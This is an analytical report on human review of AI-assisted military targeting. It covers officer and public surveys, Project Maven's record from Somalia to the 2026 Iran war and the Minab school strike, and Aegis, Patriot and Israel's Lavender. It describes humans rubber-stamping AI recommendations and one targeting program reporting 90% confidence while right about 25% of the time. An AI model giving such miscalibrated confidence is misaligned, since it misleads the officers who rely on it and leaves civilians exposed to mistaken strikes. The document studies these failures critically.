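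The versions differed in nine ways: the technology's platform, purpose, precision and autonomy, the civilian casualties it caused, the friendly forces it saved, its contribution to the mission, its regulation, and which other country had adopted it.

| Change in the scenario | Change in average trust |
|---|---|
| Highest rather than lowest level of civilian casualties | −0.31 |
| Maximum rather than moderate precision | +0.11 |
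| International regulation rather than none | +0.09 |
| Full autonomy rather than control shared with a human | −0.09 |
| Intelligence collection rather than strikes | +0.07 |
| High rather than medium contribution to the mission | +0.05 |

One step on the original five-point scale equals 0.25, so purpose, autonomy and regulation each changed trust by about a third of a step. Civilian casualties changed it by more than a full step. The platform and the identity of other adopters made no significant difference.

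Officers' average trust was almost the same under US regulation (0.66) as under international regulation (0.67), although Lushenko emphasises international oversight. Officers seem to have cared more about having rules than about who made them. They also trusted shared control more than manual operation, so more human involvement did not always increase trust. Their trust fell especially when a fully autonomous system carried out strikes.

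Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko's summary of the survey, reports nearly 100 usable responses and notes that the sample does not represent the US military. Lushenko repeated the survey with nearly 500 officer cadets at US universities, who trusted the technology more and were more willing to accept inaccurate systems, particularly when these contributed most to the mission. This is a little worrying because junior officers are more likely than war-college students to operate these systems.

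The survey is only indirect evidence about decision support. Lushenko presents it as a study of AI in strategic decision-making, but the scenario does not describe the AI as an adviser, and in some versions the AI carries out strikes. Officers were told how precise the technology was and how many civilians it had killed, whereas an officer who receives a recommendation has to judge it before knowing the result. The survey also did not vary the factors that matter most for user control, such as how much time officers would have to review a recommendation or whether they could see the evidence for it.

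### The public in nine countries

Public debate about military AI focuses on autonomous weapons, but surveys can also show whether people object to decision support. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 adult internet users between late January and early March 2026, with 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Three uses involved lethal force and three did not, and the uses within each group differed in how much they left to the machine.

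| Use of AI | Britain | Germany | United States | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.08 | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.40 |
| Recommend safe evacuation routes | 4.94 | 5.10 | 5.15 | 5.33 |
| Control drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.71 | 4.91 | 4.99 | 5.36 |
| Identify possible targets for future air strikes | 4.67 | 4.92 | 4.85 | 5.38 |
| Suggest attack options during combat | 4.45 | 4.80 | 4.83 | 5.28 |
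| Detect and destroy enemy units without human intervention | 3.89 | 4.15 | 4.31 | 5.06 |

Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in all nine countries. In the four countries shown, people rated AI that identifies targets for air strikes closer to AI that studies satellite images than to AI that attacks by itself. They therefore treat decision support differently from autonomous force, even when the decision is about whom to attack. The difference is moderate, at about 0.8 points in Britain and Germany, 0.5 in the United States and 0.3 in Taiwan.

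Most people did not reject autonomous force outright. Only the British average for autonomous lethal force was below 4, the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale. Jungherr and colleagues incorrectly give the midpoint as 3.5. The item described a defensive system, and an offensive one might well have been less popular.

General views of AI predicted support for its military use better than moral objections to autonomous weapons did. Support across the six uses was 0.45 points higher for each additional point, on a seven-point scale, of belief that AI benefits society, and 0.17 points higher for each additional point of willingness to use military force. People who strongly objected to machines making life-and-death decisions were almost as supportive of the six uses overall as others (−0.01 per point), but clearly less supportive of the fully autonomous one. Unexpectedly, people who saw more risk in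 AI were slightly more supportive of its military use (+0.10). They may fear that rivals will use it, but a survey taken at one time cannot establish the reason.

Many respondents had no firm view. They could say they were unable to judge a use, and only 567 of the 1,000 people in France rated all six uses. The researchers estimated the missing answers for their main analysis.

The questions also did not explain how a human would review the AI's suggestions. Respondents who accepted AI that proposes targets may have imagined an officer studying each one carefully, and might have answered differently if told that the officer had twenty seconds. The survey does suggest that governments will face more public pressure over autonomous weapons than over decision support, and so will have less political reason to make sure officers have time to review targets.

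### What people say and what they do

Attitude surveys can show which uses of AI people consider acceptable and what information they want before they trust a system, but measuring how many errors users will catch requires an experiment, like the one by Horowitz and Kahn.

The two kinds of evidence are consistent on civilian harm. Civilian casualties reduced the US officers' trust more than anything else Lushenko reports, and high collateral damage made the Israeli personnel most reluctant to follow advice. Both groups may have been reacting more to the harm itself than to doubts about the software.

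Evidence on how people respond to information about a system's quality is more mixed. The war-college officers said they would trust a more precise system more. This is consistent with how the West Point cadets responded to a well-tested adviser, but not with how the general public responded to one.

The British officials' scepticism fits less well with the West Point comparison, in which neither group responded much differently to an AI adviser than to a human one. Differences between the tasks may explain this. The officials discussed a single important decision with colleagues and an expert in the room, while the people identifying aircraft had seconds to answer and little at stake. If so, an official's scepticism in a meeting is weak evidence of how an analyst will behave late in a busy shift.

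Officers may use a system even if they distrust it. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, reported that officers can approve of technologies they do not trust. They may do so because they expect an enemy to use such technologies, or because their superiors have already decided. Distrust does not help an officer identify which recommendations are wrong, and an officer who has no time to check the output can only accept it or ignore it.

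## The wartime record of Maven, from Somalia to Iran

The US military has used AI from Project Maven in war since December 2017. Maven's record should show how officers treat software's output when time is short and lives depend on it, but the Pentagon keeps much of that record secret. Most of what the public knows comes from journalists, anonymous officials and Airwars, an organisation that monitors civilian harm.

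The name Maven refers both to Project Maven, which began as a Pentagon programme to detect objects in drone video, and to the Maven Smart System, the much broader platform that grew out of it. Accuracy figures for the early detection models are therefore a poor guide to the platform that the United States used against Iran in 2026.

### From object detection to a targeting platform

*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews journalist Katrina Manson's history of Maven, which draws on hundreds of interviews. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the programme until 2021, wanted software that could process drone footage. For an early demonstration, a startup received $120,000 to train a model that put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. The deputy secretary of defense approved the project in April 2017, and the team had algorithms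 running in Somalia by the end of that year.

The special operations troops there found the software useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help, they later found that it could sometimes detect people and vehicles. During one raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. But more than half of Maven's detections were wrong. Users who regularly see such mistakes have good reason to check everything, so automation bias was probably not the main problem at this stage.

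In 2018 Maven spread to more than 60 sites, at least eight of them in Afghanistan, and its models began to analyse text, photographs and security-camera feeds as well as drone video. Google decided not to renew its contract after employees protested. Palantir's prototype for displaying Maven's detections alongside other data became the Maven Smart System. In 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the system for targeting.

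The corps used Maven in earnest after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. It sent the Ukrainians "points of interest", each with an approximate location and often an elevation and a time stamp, and the Ukrainians did the shooting. With Maven's help, the corps passed on 70 points on some days. The record was 267 in one day, or about one every five minutes.

A detection is an early step towards a strike. If a model marks a shape as a vehicle, people still have to decide whose vehicle it is, whether civilians are in or near it, and whether an attack would be lawful and worthwhile. Maven now also helps with some later steps. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets in Iran and to help choose the weapons.

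A person still takes part in decisions made with Maven, but that part can be small. One officer in Manson's book described agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." We can't call this automation bias without knowing how many of the detections were wrong, but an officer working at that pace could hardly have compared each one with other intelligence. General Chris Donahue, who commanded the corps during its early support for Ukraine, agreed with Manson that Maven was a weapons system and expected all of this work to become automated eventually.

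Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). In March the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the military to make Maven a program of record, a status meant to secure its funding. Many of the new users may never work on targeting, since the Pentagon is distributing the platform to all its commands and to the National Guard Bureau.

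The Pentagon's AI chief said that Maven had also replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Having the data in one place could help users notice when two sources conflict. But losing the separate systems could leave users with less independent information for catching errors in Maven's data.

### Civilian harm in Somalia before and after Maven

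*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) uses Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in Somalia to compare the two years before Maven arrived there in December 2017 with the two years after. Airwars published the analysis jointly with The Intercept in November 2026. The first three rows of this table are from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarizes The Intercept's version, and the last row follows from the first two.

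| Measure | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The minimum number of civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the increase in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

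Only the higher toll per strike would suggest worse targeting, and it could be due to chance. The rates correspond to about nine strikes in the earlier period (one in seven) and about 31 in the later one (one in five). If the underlying risk had not changed, a gap at least that wide would still appear roughly a quarter of the time.

A larger problem is that the United States changed its rules just before Maven arrived. US forces had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. In 2017 President Trump loosened those requirements by designating part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military began using private contractors more. Any of these changes could have increased the number of strikes and the risk of each one.

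The timing also suggests that the rules contributed to the increase in strikes. Serle (2017) reported in November 2017, before Maven reached Somalia, that the rate of strikes had already doubled since Trump took office, partly because of new rules introduced that March. The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* gives the Pentagon's counts as 14 strikes in 2016, 35 in 2017 and 45 in 2018. Airwars' totals are higher because they also include strikes that the military has not acknowledged. By the Pentagon's count, strikes rose by 150% in 2017, before Maven could have had much effect, and by 29% in 2018.

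The two periods also do not separate strikes with Maven from strikes without it. The troops in Somalia disconnected the software at first, so some strikes in the second period were probably carried out without it. Information about which later strikes used it is classified. The Intercept acknowledges that other factors contributed, and that too few strikes are known to have involved AI to draw significant conclusions about its role.

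A 2018 strike near the town of El Buur shows how civilians could die in the second period for reasons that don't involve AI. It killed at least two, a 22-year-old woman and her four-year-old daughter. Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Civilians Killed by U.S. Drone Strike in Somalia* (2023) describes the military's review, which found that analysts felt pressure to carry out the strike as quickly as possible and disagreed about who was in the target vehicle, and even about how many people were in it. But the review also found that they had followed standard procedures, according to The Intercept (2023).

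The Somalia figures don't show that Maven protects civilians either. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that the technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". If Maven had made strikes much safer and nothing else had changed, the share of strikes that harmed civilians should have fallen. Looser rules could have hidden such a benefit, and they could also account for all of the increase in harm.

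According to Manson, Maven's first models correctly detected fewer than 30% of objects in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times fewer than 10%. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers had trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from that country. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars. If the military chose Somalia partly because mistakes there attracted less attention, it would also have learned less from them.

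### Barisha and the strikes of February 2024

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was focused on the compound, but Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, through Manson's book.

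A farm labourer named Barakat was in the vehicle with two friends, on his way home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off Barakat's right arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians. It opened a second review after an investigation by the US broadcaster NPR, but never released the results.

Maven correctly detected a vehicle. If Barakat's account is true, the mistake came afterwards, when people judged the vehicle to be a threat. Better detection does not prevent that mistake, and it gives people more opportunities to make it, because they can only attack vehicles they have noticed. The same capability would have protected the troops if the vehicle had carried fighters. The military has not published what else the commander saw or how long the decision took, so we cannot judge how well the commander reviewed the detection.

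The first strikes that the US military publicly linked to AI came more than four years later. On the night of 2–3 February 2024, the military attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, according to Airwars. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs US operations in the Middle East, said that month that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. The military later concluded that the strikes had "more likely than not" killed two civilians, according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*.

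The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) names one person killed as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. It also reports that CENTCOM told journalists it "did not know" whether it had used AI. The command may have been unwilling to say. But if it did not know, it could not have investigated whether a bad detection contributed to a death, and nobody could have corrected the software or the way officers used it.

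### A thousand targets in a day

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. CENTCOM said that US forces hit 1,000 targets on the first day (cited in Vision of Humanity, 2026). By 11 March the total was 5,500, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). After 38 days it was 13,000, an average of about 340 a day. Hudson, a critic of the programme, writes that Maven supported almost all of the US strikes. The Philadelphia Inquirer also reports that the Israeli military used Maven.

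A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but the staff had longer than that to review each target because many people worked at once. The military had also been preparing targets in Iran for years and could have done much of the review before the war. But planners added hundreds of locations to the lists of potential targets in the weeks before the war, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, and some of the intelligence on each target was several years old. The staff therefore had more to check as the deadline approached.

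The US military used Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, alongside Maven in this war, even though the company was then in a public dispute with the Pentagon over the terms of the model's military use. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for military intelligence officers, but does not create targets directly. This role is still influential because officers may never see a point of interest that Claude misses, though several steps remain between its output and a strike. No public account shows which Iranian targets Claude helped to find, or how often officers rejected its suggestions.

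### The Minab school strike

On the first morning of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, during classes. The local prosecutor's final count was 156 dead, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Other Iranian counts exceed 175.

The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not published its findings, so this account relies on officials who spoke to journalists. They agree that the central error was out-of-date intelligence. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guards navy base, and a US intelligence database still listed the building as part of the base. The Defense Intelligence Agency passed this information to CENTCOM with a code marking the building as a military target, and CENTCOM officers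 used it to produce the coordinates for the missiles.

The information was about ten years out of date. Satellite images examined by The New York Times show that the building was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers were gone, there were three public entrances and a sports field, and the walls were blue and pink. A US analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main military database, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). Despite that headline, the officials Bloomberg cited named AI as only one of several causes.

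Several groups should have caught the error. When the Defense Intelligence Agency's data are old, intelligence officers are supposed to verify the target with newer imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. CENTCOM's officers are also supposed to check what they receive. Specialists in preventing civilian harm might have reviewed the Minab site too, but none did before the strike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut such staff by about 90% across the Pentagon, and CENTCOM's team had shrunk from ten people to one.

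Wes Bryant, who advised the Pentagon on targeting and civilian harm until 2025, told The Intercept (2026) that the strike was a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards". He said that targeting staff commonly start with outdated imagery, so they must do further work to confirm what is there before they strike.

### Whether AI contributed to the error

Many people blamed AI almost at once. Within two weeks, an entry in the OECD's incident database, *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), stated that Maven's recommendations had contributed to the attack. The entry's text is labelled as AI-generated. It relies on the facts that the US military used AI in the war and that the strike killed civilians, but these do not establish a connection between the AI and the deaths. Others suspected Claude, partly because Anthropic's dispute with the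 Pentagon had been in the news days earlier.

Investigators examined whether AI was to blame. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the strike probably resulted from ordinary human error. The newspaper compared the strike to the US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which killed three people. The CIA had misidentified that building without AI, using outdated maps, and military planners assumed that the agency had verified the target.

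By September, the officials who spoke to Bloomberg described a larger role for AI, saying that CENTCOM staff had relied on it too heavily and had used Maven to help build and vet target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so for the school. In October, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's unpublished report lists overreliance on AI as a cause, along with flawed intelligence and out-of-date imagery.

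The two accounts are compatible. The false label came from a human-maintained database, and no public evidence shows that Maven or Claude created it or proposed the school as a target. But staff may have checked the label less carefully because they thought the software would catch such problems. That would be an error of omission, and the closest thing in Maven's record to the loss of vigilance that Bainbridge described. It can happen even when a system is not very accurate, if users believe the system is doing a job that it isn't.

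CNN's reporting from July complicates this explanation. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials repeatedly ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If so, the officials overruled correct warnings from the software because they were in a hurry, rather than deferring to it. Both reports could be true if the alerts were in different software from Maven, or if different people ignored them.

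The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If staff wrongly expected an alert, the military could train them in what Maven does not check, or add the missing check. If they ignored alerts that appeared, adding more alerts would achieve little. The military would have to make alerts harder to bypass, for example by blocking a strike until somebody confirms the age of the imagery, and accept that it could strike fewer targets in a day.

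Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. After the Minab strike, it added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. These functions could make Maven more competent and give its users more control, if users have time to act on the results. They could also encourage users to expect Maven to flag out-of-date targets, an expectation that reportedly contributed to the strike.

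We also can't tell how much of the haste was due to Maven. The order for a very large opening assault set the deadline, and staff cuts reduced the number of people who might have objected. But without software to prepare targets, commanders might not have planned to hit 1,000 in a day, and they might have had longer to examine each one. They might still have hit the school, since it was next to a real naval base and had been in the database for more than a decade.

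According to a Lawfare article, the blame lies with the Pentagon's "deeply flawed decision-making process for target selection", not with the presence of AI in it. Most of the evidence supports this. However, that process includes how staff use software, so AI could still have made an existing weakness worse.

### The Pentagon's account and its critics

The US government has said little publicly about the strike. Trump at first blamed Iran, then said in June that "mistakes are made" and that nobody had done it on purpose. Associated Press (2026) noted in July that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released any findings. Members of Congress demanded the findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October Bloomberg reported that the findings had been nearly complete for months, and that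 Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold them until after the midterm elections on 3 November. They had still not been released by early December.

In September the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the strike was a war crime. It said the school was clearly identifiable and that the failure to update the database went beyond negligence. The State Department said the mission's report was not credible. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had already argued in March that using such old intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Neither conclusion depends on what AI did, because the duty to verify a target falls on the people who attack it.

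Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a conference in September that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. He described the result of combining its algorithms with operators' own improvements as "magic on the battlefield", and said that AI helps leaders make better decisions faster. The number of targets struck is evidence of speed, but it does not show that the decisions were better.

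Critics had challenged this reasoning six days earlier, on 16 September, at a hearing in Washington of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives. Oliverio (2026) reports the testimony in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", because a person may make the final decision without enough information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation. She said AI had cut decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and doubted that someone supervising several systems could recognise a bad recommendation in time.

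Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA added that, at such speed, it is hard to establish afterwards whether anyone exercised real judgement before a strike. This is a different complaint from Mysyshyn's. An officer who examined a target properly might be unable to prove it, because approving the target without looking could leave the same record.

Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, thought policymakers pay too much attention to how autonomous a system is. He urged them to ask whether a system relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular environment and whether anyone can audit its decisions. A small change in the input to a statistical system can produce a very different output, and the more complex the system, the harder it is to work out later why it made a recommendation.

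The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. The witnesses were concerned with an earlier stage, when software influences the choice of target. The department's 2026 AI strategy calls for an "AI-first" force that redesigns its working methods around what AI can do, which is likely to increase the number of recommendations further.

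Some former officials think the speed has not even served its military purpose. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former deputy assistant secretary of state, said that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region. In the worked example of Systems A and B, the case for accepting more mistakes depended on whether the armed force needed the extra strikes. Feldstein's criticism suggests that the US may not have needed all of them in Iran.

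### Measuring speed, accuracy and review

The evidence that Maven speeds up targeting is strong and consistent. It includes figures from Ukraine and Iran, officers' accounts, a reported fall in targeting time from hours to minutes, and a claim that 20 people using Maven matched a cell of 2,000. Its accuracy in combat is almost unknown. Some early detection rates are available from Somalia, but no comparable figure for Iran is public.

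One confirmed disaster is not enough to estimate an error rate. If 1% of the 13,000 targets in Iran were wrong, that would mean 130 mistaken strikes, and most might have gone unnoticed because they hit an empty building or a site journalists could not reach. The 1% is only an illustration, and the true rate could be much lower or higher. To estimate it reliably, the military would have to take a random sample of strikes and establish what was at each location.

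A system's reported confidence cannot replace such checks. A general told Defense One, in remarks that Air Force Times repeats, that an experimental Air Force targeting program was right about 25% of the time in realistic conditions but reported 90% confidence. The program was not Maven. The general attributed the errors to training on the wrong data. An officer who saw only the 90% figure would have had good reason to accept the program's recommendations.

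To find out whether Maven changes the risk to civilians, researchers would need to know which strikes used it and for what, since finding a target and choosing a weapon carry different risks. They would then need to compare those strikes with others made under the same rules against similar targets. The Pentagon could do this with its own records. Maven reached more than 60 sites in 2018, probably at different times, so analysts could compare sites that had it with sites that did not yet have it. They would also need many more strikes than Somalia provides. To reliably detect a rise from one in seven to one in five, a study would need nearly 700 strikes in each group. The war with Iran involved far more strikes than that, but perhaps few that did not use Maven.

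Measuring human review would require different records, showing how many recommendations each officer received, how long they spent on each, what other intelligence they opened, and how many recommendations they rejected. Investigators would also have to establish which recommendations were wrong, because the number of rejections alone doesn't show whether officers rejected the right ones. For Minab, logs of the alerts and who bypassed them might settle whether staff trusted the software too much or ignored it. A modern platform could presumably record most of this automatically.

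Public information is becoming scarcer, however. theiceman reports in *Why won’t the Pentagon say if it’s using AI* that the Pentagon will not say whether it has used Maven in its strikes on alleged drug-smuggling boats in the Caribbean. In Somalia, US Africa Command had acknowledged 106 strikes in 2026 by 3 December. DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* that in 2025 the command stopped publishing its casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm.

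## The record of other systems: Aegis, Patriot, Gaza and Ukraine

An official inquiry into an older system, the US Navy's Aegis, drew on logs of what people saw and did before a mistaken attack. The Pentagon has not published such logs for Maven. Several inquiries also examined the Patriot air-defence system. Neither system used modern AI, but in both cases people had minutes or less to decide whether to fire. The Aegis crew would probably have done better to rely more on the system's data, and the Patriot crews to rely less on their system. What the public knows about Israel's targeting software in Gaza comes much more from anonymous officers.

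### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. Aegis, the system that combines the ship's radar, displays and weapons control, recorded the data available on the operators' consoles, so investigators could compare it with what the crew remembered.

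The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that the aircraft had climbed steadily since take-off, stayed inside its commercial airway and transmitted a civilian identification code. The crew nevertheless told the ship's commander, Captain Rogers, that the aircraft was an F-14 fighter and, shortly before the ship fired, that it was descending.

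The F-14 label probably came from a quirk of the equipment. An operator selected the aircraft as it left Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport, and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on the screen moved with the aircraft, but the area the equipment checked for identification codes stayed at the airport unless the operator moved it by hand. Atmospheric conditions were also carrying signals unusually far. The operator saw a military code, which could have come from an aircraft on the ground, and announced an F-14. A colleague then added that label to the ship's large screens.

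The altitude error is harder to explain. One sailor repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, although his console should have shown it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts evidence to fit what they expect. The investigators also thought the sailor might have confused altitude with range, which was falling. The captain's air-defence adviser passed on the reports without checking his own console, and the large screens could not show altitude in real time.

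Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and he was directing a gun battle for much of that time. The investigators judged the crew adequately trained, except that an inexperienced officer held one important air-defence post. They recommended exercises in which drones imitate airliners among simulated attackers, an option to show altitude on the large screens, and a study of whether the listening area could be made to follow the selected aircraft.

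The investigators thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the altitude error might have been pivotal, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft was approaching and had not answered warnings. The captain of the Sides, a nearby US frigate, judged that the aircraft was not a threat, but he was under less pressure because it was not heading for his ship and he was not fighting gunboats.

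*What is Human in Judgment?* calls the disaster an example of algorithm aversion, saying that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification. The inquiry contradicts that account. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, and that this decision was "still a matter for human judgment". The system held data that pointed to an airliner, but much of the crew misread it or never looked at it. One officer did notice the aircraft climbing and told Captain Rogers that it might be commercial. Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement, and the ship fired about two minutes later. Trusting computers more would not have helped the crew much unless the displays had also made the altitude easier to see.

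### Patriot's false alarms in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units shot down a British Tornado, killing both of its crew, and later a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, says that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but waiting would have been dangerous if the target had been a missile.

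The Patriot crew also had little to check the computer against. The Tornado's identification equipment had failed without the aircrew knowing. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler method of identification, and its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The British board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the Patriot crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

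The Patriot computer's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types found worldwide. The board said they should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. Whoever chose the criteria had made part of the firing decision long before the Tornado took off, and the Patriot crew had a minute to notice that the criteria did not suit this war.

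The F/A-18 was shot down because of a different failure, one of understanding. After the Tornado incident, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before the system fired. Hawley recounts that radar interference then produced a false ballistic-missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready, and the interceptor hit the F/A-18. The officer either did not know or had forgotten that the system would fire automatically. Automation bias does not describe this error well, since the officer had not yet decided to accept the computer's classification.

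Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that operational tests had already shown Patriot misclassifying aircraft, but that operators' training did not cover this. An Army board criticised that training as "rote drills". According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft "have atrophied". This resembles the loss of skill that Bainbridge described, although the Army's choice of what to teach caused it at least as much as the automation did.

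Patriot's reputation also contributed. Hawley writes that after the system's apparent success against Iraqi Scuds in 1991, the Army gave operators less training and used less experienced crews. The user-level trade-off can therefore begin when an organisation believes its system is competent, correctly or not, and spends less on the people who supervise it.

Coalition flights so outnumbered enemy missiles in the 2003 Iraq war that even a very accurate classifier could have produced a high proportion of false alarms. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. If Patriot had wrongly classified only one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been false. Two of the 11 actual US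 Patriot engagements hit friendly aircraft. A crew told that the computer was right about 99.99% of friendly flights might have trusted its alarms far too much.

The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which would require new software, displays and training. By 2017 the Army was teaching crews how to question the system's classifications, according to Hawley, but had not substantially lengthened their training.

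### Gospel, Lavender and "Where's Daddy?"

The Israeli military has used several AI systems to find targets in Gaza since October 2023. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, reportedly identifies buildings and facilities that militants may be using. The Conversation reports that it generates targets "almost automatically". Lavender gives people scores that estimate how likely they are to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. "Where's Daddy?" tracks people whom Lavender has marked and alerts the military when they return home, often to their families.

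Accounts differ on how the systems work together. *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation, describes Gospel as an umbrella system that receives other algorithms' estimates, according to The Jerusalem Post. A person's score could rise if they were in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changed their address or phone.

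Changing address may have been a poor sign that someone was a militant in this war. Human Rights Watch (2024) reports that on 13 October 2023 the Israeli military ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to move south within 24 hours. Unless the military adjusted the scores, obeying that order could have made a civilian look more like a militant.

The most serious allegations about Lavender come from an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine (2024) and its partner Local Call. Its sources are six Israeli intelligence officers, each identified only by an initial. According to Dawn, they said the army relied almost completely on Lavender in the first weeks of the war, and that the system marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Global Player, citing the same investigation, reports that about 10% of these were errors. If both figures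 are right, Lavender wrongly marked up to about 3,700 people, though the military did not necessarily attack all of them.

According to an extract in Longreads (2024), officers reviewing Lavender's targets did not have to examine the underlying intelligence or establish why the system had chosen them. One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. This check could show that Lavender had wrongly marked a woman, but not that it had wrongly marked a male teacher or shopkeeper.

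At 20 seconds each, reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours, or less than three days for ten people working eight-hour shifts. One hundred people could have spent half an hour on each name in a little over three weeks. If the testimony is accurate, the reviews were so quick because of decisions about how fast the campaign should go and how many people should check the targets, not just because there were so many names.

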